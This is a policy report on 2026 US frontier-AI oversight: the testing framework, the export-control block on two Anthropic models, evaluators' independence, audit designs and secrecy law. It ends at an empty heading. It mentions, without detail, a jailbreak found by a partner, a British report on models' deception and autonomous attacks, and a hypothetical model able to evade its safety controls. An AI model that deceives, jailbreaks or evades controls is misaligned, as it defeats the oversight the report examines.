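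The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished, but it did not release the document, the measures the framework would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day, more than a dozen companies discussed the framework with officials at a closed meeting, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai described in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Officials confirmed they would share the details only with the companies present, and some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what the public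 still did not know, including which models the framework covered.

Two people at the August meeting said that government advisers had told companies the testing would not apply to open-weight models for now. This leaves a large gap, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. However, testing open models might put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese developers, who would not take part. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had lobbied against early restrictions on open models, but the reporting does not show whether that was why the government excluded these models.

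The test also covers only cyber capabilities. OpenAI restricts access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, because of worries about biological weapons. A model like that could fall below the NSA's threshold even if it were highly capable in virology.

The 30-day review period was a compromise. The draft that Trump dropped in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The median gap between a leading company's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to a tracker cited by R&D World. At that pace, a company would often have finished its next model before a 90-day review ended, and a 30-day review takes up about 60% of the gap. The industry's complaint about 90 days was therefore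 reasonable, but its pace also leaves testers little time to find problems that are hard to see.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not specify the resources for building the benchmark. It also warns that the review could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

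### Who gets a model early

Before June, developers chose their own early partners, Anthropic through a programme called Project Glasswing and OpenAI through one called Daybreak. Early access lets a bank or a software company fix security flaws in its systems before attackers get a similar model. It also has commercial value, since a security company that has used the model for weeks can offer customers something its rivals cannot.

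Trusted partners are also outside experts. They try the model on real systems and report what they find, so the choice of partners partly determines who can warn the government about a problem. According to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr, CNBC reported that the new process could give the White House a decisive say over that choice.

The government may know which power companies or hospitals most need protection, and a developer choosing alone might prefer its best customers. But officials with no written criteria could also favour their friends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, warned that the arrangement could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. The Federation suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should publish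 criteria based on what a partner does, such as running a water system. This would reduce the risk with little loss of secrecy.

### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced two models off the market. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and that the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern.

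The evidence came from a trusted partner, which had told the government about a jailbreak that could give Fable's users abilities like those of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that similar ones worked on other public models.

Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold access to Claude through its cloud business, so a ban could cost it money, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon also develops its own AI models and works for the Pentagon. These interests do not show whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials thought, and the government published no evidence on that technical question.

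The fullest version of the White House's account comes from The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of other reporting. According to that summary, a White House official said that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and believed it had "proof". Officials then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing it. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told him he was making a "bad decision". The export controls followed shortly afterwards.

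If this account is right, the government tried persuasion first and had some technical support for its concern. But it followed little formal process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according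 to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

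### Whether the process is voluntary

A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases, saying that companies cooperate voluntarily and decide for themselves when and how widely to release a model. That is harder to believe because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote when he lifted the controls that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

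The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls are now an implicit threat behind every request the government makes. Dean Ball and the libertarian Cato Institute have similar worries. Cato adds that a future administration could use the same powers against a company whose models it considered too "woke" or biased, while claiming to be concerned about safety.

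Under one clause of the order, nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing. This did not protect Anthropic, because the government relied on export law instead. The clause limits what officials can do under that section, and the order separately preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Whether export law reaches this far is a separate question. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use unprecedented, because Lutnick took rules on transferring sensitive technology and applied them to people who were merely using a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the possibility of access counts as releasing technology under the Commerce Department's own rules.

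"Licensing" is still somewhat too strong a word. In a licensing system, every covered product needs approval before release, and the applicant normally has published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic released its models without asking for a licence. The episode shows that a developer that resists a request to withdraw a model may within hours lose the right to offer it. In one respect this is worse for the developer than licensing, because it has no criteria to meet in advance. The episode doesn't show what happens to a developer that declines the 30-day review, because the voluntary framework did not yet exist.

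The Center concedes that action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes letting the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. This seems a sensible compromise, since the government sometimes needs to act in a day but does not need to keep its reasons secret for months.

Developers that sell to the government have a further reason to cooperate, because they would be reluctant to refuse a customer's request. The order does not make the review a condition of a contract, but TechTarget questions whether it will be optional in practice for companies that already work with federal agencies or are bidding for contracts.

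### CAISSI's place in the process

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has more experience testing frontier models than most agencies, but the order does not name it. According to BGR, the May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The final text adds him, acting through the director of NIST, the centre's parent institute, but does not require the NSA director to consult him about a determination.

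The centre has also lost its leaders. Collin Burns was removed in April, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. The concern had some basis, since there are so few frontier developers that a director who had to stay out of every decision about a former employer would miss a large part of the job. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and the reports mention only Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Officials may have been worried about a conflict of interest or about putting someone from a disliked company in charge, and the public evidence does not show which.

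Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. In November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling the role in addition to his own. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Britain's better-funded AI Security Institute was still publishing that summer. 高 mentions a British report that warned of deception and autonomous attacks by leading models.

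Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear political interference. The White House wants American companies to move fast, and a small centre with an acting director would find it hard to refuse a request to soften a finding. The informal reporting line may also leave few records of who asked for what. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says that decisions that matter this much to the public should be explained publicly.

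Others hope that closer contact with the White House will give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. They have a point, because even an independent tester can be useless if nobody consults it. The centre's independence did not help it much in June, when people closer to the president made the decision on Fable and Mythos.

The order of events complicates the case for interference. The centre had stopped publishing by August, and the informal reporting apparently began later, so the new arrangement probably did not cause the stoppage. Staff departures, a shift towards classified work or earlier pressure might explain it. It would be reassuring if the centre started publishing again, including results that embarrassed a company the White House liked. More funding without publication would only partly support the hopeful reading, since the centre could become busier and better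 known inside government while the public learned nothing from it.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want competent testers, but it would also benefit if one federal centre's approval made other reviews unnecessary. The request is some evidence that the centre does more than hinder developers.

### What METR and other evaluators add

Independent evaluators can publish without White House approval, hire without federal pay limits and compare models from companies that are reluctant to be compared, all of which are difficult for a government centre. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete without help. These measurements give people outside the companies a way to judge whether the systems are improving quickly.

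What outside evaluators can find depends largely on what the developer lets them see. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking exists could miss a serious mistake, such as using the wrong person's card, that only a record of every step would reveal. For an unreleased model, the developer controls that record, along with the number of queries, the version tested and the time available.

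METR had access to OpenAI's o3 model for about three weeks before its release in April 2025. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI provided much more access, including to the model's internal reasoning. METR disclosed that, because of the sensitive information involved, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. The greater access made METR's conclusions more informative, but it also gave OpenAI power over the text, which readers had to take into account. METR was right to disclose the condition, though readers could not know how the report would have differed without it.

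Payment is a separate problem. METR says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits. Commercial evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest, since a company that sells testing to OpenAI wants OpenAI to hire it again. A nonprofit that charges nothing can also feel some of this pressure, because it has little to publish without access to new models.

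The people doing this work also know each other. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI and later joined the government's testing centre. Such ties are expected in a small field, and experience at a developer helps an evaluator know where to look. But organisations staffed from the same circle may share blind spots, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. Their staff may worry more about AI systems escaping control, for example, than about an agency chatbot that wrongly denies someone a benefit.

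Finally, a developer can stop cooperating. The Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator can then tell the public that it had no access. This may embarrass the company, but it does not make the model safer.

### Three designs for outside checking

The White House Accord, California's proposals and the European Union's AI Act give outsiders quite different roles. The California columns describe two measures as written in 2025, and later amendments may have changed them.

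| | Auditor under the accord | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The developer | The attorney general approves private certifiers; developers apply to one | The company under audit, from auditors on a state register | The European Commission |
| Who pays | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the company under audit | The Commission |
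| Who can dismiss | Presumably the developer | The attorney general can withdraw approval | Presumably the company; the state takes complaints | The Commission |
| Who sees the findings | A committee of the developer's board | The developer; the state receives annual reports | The company under audit | The EU AI Office, which informs member states' representatives |

#### The accord's auditor

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House AI accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control at each company: safeguards on its models, an internal team that checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clauses.

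The arrangement resembles a financial audit, in which a company also hires and pays the firm that checks its accounts. In the United States, however, a public company's audit committee chooses the auditor, the auditor publishes an opinion, and a separate regulator inspects the auditor's work. The accord includes such a committee but leaves out the published opinion and the regulator. It also does not define "independent", so a firm that earns most of its income from one developer might qualify as independent.

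The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies will meet to develop standards themselves. This is reasonable while nobody knows the best test, but it means that two companies can both pass very different audits. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

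The board committee is probably the most useful addition. An evaluator who tells only the product team about a dangerous flaw may never hear about it again, whereas directors who have been warned would struggle to deny later that they knew. But directors also have a duty to the company's owners, and delaying a major model could cost them a lot of money.

Google and Anthropic have proposed stronger arrangements. According to 高, Google wants an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary safety audits, while Anthropic supports compulsory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI would rather have states such as California, New York and Illinois pass similar safety laws, which Congress could then turn into a national standard. All three proposals would give a large company fewer sets of rules to follow, though Anthropic's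 would probably restrict it the most.

#### California's certifiers and auditors

SB 813 would create a market in certification for AI models. The state attorney general would approve private organisations with credible plans for controlling serious risks, and those organisations would certify models that met their standards. Certified developers would have some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. They would take part to get this protection, so the state would not need to compel them or build a large testing agency.

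Certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient. If certifier A demands six weeks of tests and certifier B demands one, and both certificates offer the same legal protection, most developers will prefer B. The attorney general could withdraw B's approval, but only after noticing the problem, and that would require staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. Credit rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate complicated securities and could shop around for better ratings.

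AB 1405 would require people who carry out AI audits under state law to register with a state agency and pay a fee, and it would let the public report misconduct by auditors. Registration would make it easier to identify who did an audit and to notice repeated complaints about one firm. It would not change who hires the auditor, and the audit report would still go to the company that commissioned it.

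#### The EU's scientific panel

Developers neither appoint nor pay the European panel. The Commission can appoint up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, take no instructions from anyone, and publicly declare their interests. The independence requirement excludes the company engineers who know frontier models best. It should also prevent the ties to a single company that were associated with favourable votes in Pham-Kanter's study of drug committees.

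The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", for which it must give reasons. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model should be classified as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or have the model evaluated, and it may appoint panel members to do the evaluation.

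The EU also publishes its main threshold. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, so a scientist who can estimate a model's training compute can argue publicly that it belongs in the category. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model can be very good at hacking. The NSA's test of actual hacking skill may well identify the right models more accurately, but nobody outside the process can check whether it does.

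The panel is independent of developers but depends on the Commission, which chooses its members and decides whether to act on an alert. The panel cannot order a company to hand over a model, and it has to ask the Commission to request any information it needs from a developer. If the Commission wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government over an American model, it could respond to an alert very slowly.

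Still, members of the panel know whom to warn and what the warning must contain. An American expert who finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model has no equivalent procedure under the June order. Amazon had the access to find a jailbreak and the contacts to make the government take it seriously, but a university researcher might have had neither.

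## Records, secrecy and who can demand answers

People with no part in the government's tests can still try to find out who advised it and what they recommended. The main American law on advice from groups is the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. It applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a committee to get collective advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal official. FACA covers PCAST, whose members include technology executives and investors.

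### What FACA opens to the public

A committee must file a charter before it meets. The charter states the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its estimated cost and how often it will meet. The charter normally expires after two years unless the government renews it. Members' points of view must be "fairly balanced", and the appointing official must guard against undue influence by special interests.

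The committee must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, open them to the public, and accept written statements. Anyone can inspect its minutes, drafts, working papers and reports, apart from material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the general law on requesting records from federal agencies.

A court can easily tell whether a committee published a notice. Balance is harder to enforce, because the Act does not define it and some judges have concluded that they have no workable standard to apply.

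Much of the advice on frontier AI falls outside the Act. FACA covers groups, so it did not require anyone to announce the call or keep minutes when Sacks reportedly talked Trump out of an executive order in May 2026. The Act also normally does not apply when officials meet with several people and ask for their individual views rather than a joint recommendation. The closed August meeting with more than a dozen AI companies about the testing framework might fit that exception.

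Groups made up only of officials are exempt too, even if outsiders take part in their meetings. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Critics of the task force suspected that industry lobbyists had in effect been members. The court held that outsiders who attend and speak are members only if they have a vote or, when the group decides by consensus, a veto. Under that test, the Super Intelligence Force could keep its meetings closed even if Sacks and Condoleezza Rice attended, as long as only the officials decide.

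A committee can also do most of its work in subgroups. Under GSA's regulations, a subgroup that reports to the full committee generally does not have to meet in public. The full committee must then discuss the subgroup's findings, not just approve them, but that discussion may be all the public sees of several months' work. The government can also close all or part of a meeting to protect classified material or trade secrets. PCAST's study for the Force covers cybersecurity and biosecurity, which will give the government good reasons to close meetings.

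### The National Security Commission on AI

The main court case on AI advice and open records concerned a commission that Congress created in 2018 to study AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which met in private. Its other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all had a commercial interest in government spending on AI.

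The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, sued in September 2019 for the commission's records and access to its meetings. The government replied that FOIA did not apply because the commission only gave advice and had no power of its own. In December Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument because Congress had called the commission an "independent establishment" of the federal government, and FOIA's definition of an agency includes establishments in the executive branch.

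The commission then began to release records, including a 2019 slide presentation on China's technology industry that described surveillance as one of AI's first and best customers. The slides let outsiders see what the commission's members were reading as they worked on their recommendations, but did not show that any company had steered the commission.

After losing on FOIA, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. Judge McFadden disagreed in June 2020, finding nothing in the two laws that prevented a body from being both. The commission held a public meeting the following month and several more before its final report in March 2021. By the time of the ruling, however, it had been meeting privately for more than a year and had published an interim report.

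The case is less useful against the bodies that advise on AI now. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the decision on FOIA depended on the words Congress used for this commission. Congress did not create the Super Intelligence Force, and the president's immediate staff are not an agency under FOIA, so anyone seeking the Force's papers would need a different argument.

### The opinion on private advisers

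Executive privilege is the president's power to withhold some information from Congress, the courts and the public. In August 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), which concludes that the privilege can cover talks with people who do not work for the executive branch. The communication has to meet three conditions:

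- it relates to the president's official decisions, and not to his personal or other non-official affairs;
- it involves or reflects communications with the president or his direct advisers;
- it was confidential at the time, and the president has kept it so.

The office later explains the second condition more narrowly. Anything said to the president can qualify, but what his direct advisers received from others can qualify only if the advisers solicited it.

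Sacks's call to the president in May about an executive order would probably meet all three conditions. The press reports of it would not end the privilege, because the office thinks only a deliberate, authorised disclosure can do that. Jensen Huang's conversation with Trump on a conference stage, over a loudspeaker, was plainly not confidential. Demis Hassabis's pitch to White House officials for an industry-funded standards body might fall outside the second condition if nobody had asked him for it.

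The office reasons from the purpose of the privilege, which is to help presidents get frank advice. People speak less frankly if they expect their words to be published. Presidents also need knowledge that their staff lack, so the office sees little sense in protecting only conversations between federal employees. It even thinks that private advisers may need more protection than officials, because advisers have taken no oath and may fear that unpopular advice will harm their business.

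It supports this with historical examples, from Andrew Jackson's "Kitchen Cabinet" of friends and associates to the banker J.P. Morgan, who advised Grover Cleveland in 1895 to buy gold with government bonds. Morgan is an awkward example because he led the group of financiers who bought those bonds and resold them at a profit, which gave Congress good reason to ask what he had told the president.

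The most direct legal objection is that no court has ruled this way. Executive Functions' *OLC's Strange Opinion on Private Advisers* calls it misleading to claim that precedent settles the question. The office relies heavily on a 1997 appeals court decision that extended the privilege to material that White House advisers "solicited and received from others". But that court did not consider private parties, and warned that the privilege should stay as narrow as its purpose allows. A 1993 decision about Hillary Clinton's health care task force expressed concern for the president's freedom to consult private citizens, but it interpreted FACA and did not decide whether a subpoena could compel disclosure of such conversations.

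Treating an adviser who has a financial interest like one who has none is also a problem. Under FOIA, some courts let agencies withhold a consultant's advice as if an employee had written it. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend that treatment to Native American tribes that had written to the Interior Department about water rights, because the tribes were arguing for their own claims. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the case in a footnote and sets this line of decisions aside, since it mostly concerns FOIA's wording and not the president. But the distinction between interested and disinterested advisers makes sense for the president's advisers too. An investor who asks Trump to drop a safety review is in some respects closer to the tribes than to a disinterested consultant.

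A president who wants a confidential adviser can already appoint one as a special government employee, who must comply with section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. The opinion would give informal advisers the same confidentiality without that duty.

Even in the office's view, the privilege isn't absolute. Congress can overcome it by showing that the information is "demonstrably critical" to its work, and courts can order disclosure when a criminal case specifically needs the information. A court may consider the general question fairly soon. The American Bar Association, which is suing over the administration's treatment of law firms, has subpoenaed Trump's personal lawyer Boris Epshteyn, and the Justice Department is resisting the subpoena partly on grounds of privilege. Neither Congress nor the courts have to follow the opinion in the meantime.

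### The November order to contractors

The opinion appeared while Democrats were planning to bypass the White House by subpoenaing companies, colleges and private citizens if they won in November, according to Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026). They won both chambers, and on 20 November, less than three weeks after the election, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026).

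The order requires every federal contractor and subcontractor to tell the White House and its contracting agency immediately about any congressional request concerning its communications or work with the executive branch. The company must then follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. If it does not, agencies must consider penalties, such as ending its contracts or barring it from future ones.

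Talking Points Memo (2026) reported that contractors need the White House's permission before they can share information with Congress. That is stricter than the order's main provisions, which require contractors to give notice and follow instructions about privileged communications. The practical difference could be small for a cautious company, which may well wait for a reply before sending anything.

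The order leaves a lot undefined. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) points out that "congressional request" could include an informal letter from a single member who has no power to compel an answer. The order sets no deadline for the White House to respond or for OMB to write the required guidance, and it provides no procedure for a contractor that disagrees. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026) adds that the order covers procurement contracts and applies to requests that were already pending, but does not expressly cover grants. It is therefore unclear whether the order covers the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon signed with AI companies. Most of those companies also sell through GSA, so any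 gap may not help them much.

The administration has a reasonable concern that a contractor might hand over sensitive government emails without realising that the president could object. According to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), the order's stated purpose is to give the executive branch a chance to assert its privileges first. A rule requiring notice and a short delay would have done that. The order is much harder to defend because a company may lose its contracts for obeying a lawful subpoena.

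Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist whose comments had anticipated part of GSA's AI clause, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Courts have not yet ruled on the order. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* predicts challenges over Congress's power to issue subpoenas, contractors' freedom of speech, and whether the procurement law Trump relied on allows such an order.

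### An AI supplier called to testify

Suppose that in February 2027 a House committee investigates how agencies chose an AI model. It asks the developer for notes of its chief executive's conversations with Trump, its emails with GSA about the price, and the safety tests it ran before release.

The company would have to report the request immediately. The White House could claim privilege over the notes under the August opinion. The emails with GSA would not count as presidential communications, although the executive branch also claims a weaker privilege for agencies' internal discussions. The safety tests would be the hardest to withhold, because the order covers communications and the company ran the tests for itself.

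If the White House told the company to withhold the notes and the committee then subpoenaed them, the company could not obey both. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, describes the choice as between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow".

Contempt of Congress can lead to prison, and the order gives no protection against it. Trump's Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for following the White House's instructions, but a later administration could, because prosecutors have five years to bring a case. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026), relying on an agency's word that something is privileged would also be risky. When the appeals court in Washington upheld the contempt conviction of Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser, it held that only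 the president can invoke executive privilege.

The company's best course would probably be to send the committee everything that nobody claims is privileged and ask the president to make any formal claim himself. Its executives would still have to appear if subpoenaed, even if they declined to answer some questions. Leaving the dispute to the government has a precedent. When a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T in 1976 for records of national security wiretaps, the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The court pushed the two branches to negotiate, and they eventually settled. The November order lets the administration threaten the company instead of going to court itself.

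An AI supplier has particular reason to take that threat seriously. Agencies dropped Anthropic within hours of a post by Trump, and the company needed six months to win a final judgment on most of its claims in one of its two cases. Larry Ellison, the Oracle founder who sits on PCAST, may provide an early test. He was due to testify on 10 December about the medical records system his company is building for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

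Individual employees have more protection than their employers. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that the order leaves in place the laws protecting contractors' staff who report serious wrongdoing to Congress. An AI company could not lawfully dismiss an engineer for telling a congressional committee that a model sold to a civilian agency was dangerous. Those laws do not apply to intelligence agencies, where some of the most sensitive uses of frontier models take place.

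### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. They will then chair House committees and be able to issue subpoenas. When eight members of Congress asked Sacks in 2025 for a list of the days he had worked, he could ignore them. A committee could compel him to hand over the list, or call him as a witness. The White House will also lose an argument it used in November, when it told senior Democrats on House committees that their demands did not count as requests from the House because they were not yet in charge.

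A new majority cannot make the Justice Department prosecute someone who defies a subpoena. The House can sue, but that is slow. It subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. The next House will last only two years, so a witness who delays that long may never have to answer.

Democrats could also attach conditions to agencies' budgets or try to extend the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) to informal groups. Trump can veto either measure, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him. The election also does not require the president to disclose whom he has called.

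Committees also have to choose what to investigate. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) lists planned inquiries into corporate donations to White House construction projects, political interference at the Justice Department and agreements with drug companies. AI purchasing is not on the list, but a committee could still call Huang, one of the government's AI advisers, over his gift towards Trump's ballroom.

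### Who else can compel answers

Congress is one of several bodies that can demand information about advice:

| Body | What it can compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of an agency | The agency's records; documents from contractors and other outsiders by subpoena | Most cannot force outsiders to testify; the White House has no inspector general |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, by lawsuit if necessary; contractors' records on many contracts | The president or OMB's director can block some sensitive records; agencies need not follow its advice |
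| Courts | Documents and testimony from parties and witnesses; release of records; an end to unlawful conduct | Someone with a legal right to sue has to bring a case |
| House or Senate committee | Documents and testimony from companies, officials and private citizens | Enforcement depends on prosecutors or a lawsuit; witnesses may claim privilege |
| One member of Congress | Nothing | Can ask, and publish the refusal |

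Inspectors general would be well placed to examine a consultancy that had advised an agency to buy its partner's model, because they could see both sides of the correspondence. But they serve inside the executive branch, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in his first week back in office. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The White House has no inspector general, so none could examine the advice Sacks gave while he worked there.

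GAO works for Congress, so it is harder for the president to control. It can examine contractors' records on most negotiated contracts, and normally on Pentagon prototype agreements worth more than $5 million, so it could study how the department chose its four AI suppliers. In November Government Executive reported that Trump had nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director, to lead GAO for a 15-year term. Ueland promised to oversee the administration he had helped to run and denied being "a plant". His appointment would let an official from one of the offices GAO audits most closely decide when GAO should sue for records.

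Lawsuits have so far produced the most detailed evidence about AI. Anthropic's lawsuit revealed the Pentagon's risk memorandum, the emails with Amodei and the weak report from an unnamed vendor. The company could get these records because the government had harmed it directly. A citizen who suspects that an investor influenced a purchase would find it much harder to get into court.

### Reasons to keep advice confidential

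Secrecy can protect the advice that officials most need. An engineer may want to warn the White House that her company's new model can evade its safety controls. If she expects a committee to publish her name, she might stay silent or speak only through the company's lawyers, who will leave out the worst part. The August opinion's argument about candour is most persuasive in cases like this.

Security is another good reason for secrecy. Publishing details of a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it helps attackers, as does publishing an unpatched flaw in a power company's software. Trade secrets matter too, because developers give unreleased models to the Commerce Department's testing centre voluntarily and might stop if competitors could obtain the test results through a records request.

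All of this supports withholding what an adviser said, but gives much less support to hiding that a meeting took place or which companies the adviser had invested in. British departments regularly publish lists of the outside organisations that ministers have met, with a short note of the subject. The notes are often vague, but readers can at least see who had access. An American equivalent could leave out whistleblowers and delay entries about urgent security problems. It would also let the public ask better questions about the testing framework.

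### Whether disclosure makes advice better

Publishing an adviser's interests helps outsiders investigate. Sacks's financial disclosures, for example, let journalists count his AI investments. But disclosure doesn't necessarily help the official receiving the advice, and an experiment with jars of coins suggests that it can make things worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked 147 people to act as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing each jar's value accurately. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some estimators about this second incentive.

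| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by an extra $2.67. But advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses ended up $1.33 higher than without disclosure. Although the average guess of $18.14 was close to the jars' average value of about $18, individual guesses were further off in both directions, and estimators earned less than when they knew nothing about the conflict.

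The researchers suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers who expect listeners to discount a suggestion can start higher to compensate. The warning may also ease advisers' consciences, since listeners now know to be careful. Estimators could not tell how much to subtract, and a high number tends to pull people's guesses upwards even when they distrust it. An official who learns that a consultancy earns commission from one developer has the same problem. She knows the advice may be slanted, but not whether the model is slightly or much worse than the consultancy claims.

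Unlike students guessing at coins, officials buying software can hire a second adviser and may deal with the same firm for years. Later experiments also show that the effects of disclosure depend on the circumstances. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure weakened when a third party made the disclosure or people could decide in private. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure worked much better when listeners could also punish a biased adviser.

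The most encouraging result, from Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), is that many advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest gave up the conflicting payment if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A consultancy could avoid a conflict fairly easily by refusing commission on government sales, but a venture capitalist with hundreds of stakes in private companies would find it much harder, even if his list of investments were public.

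## When former advisers criticise the government in public

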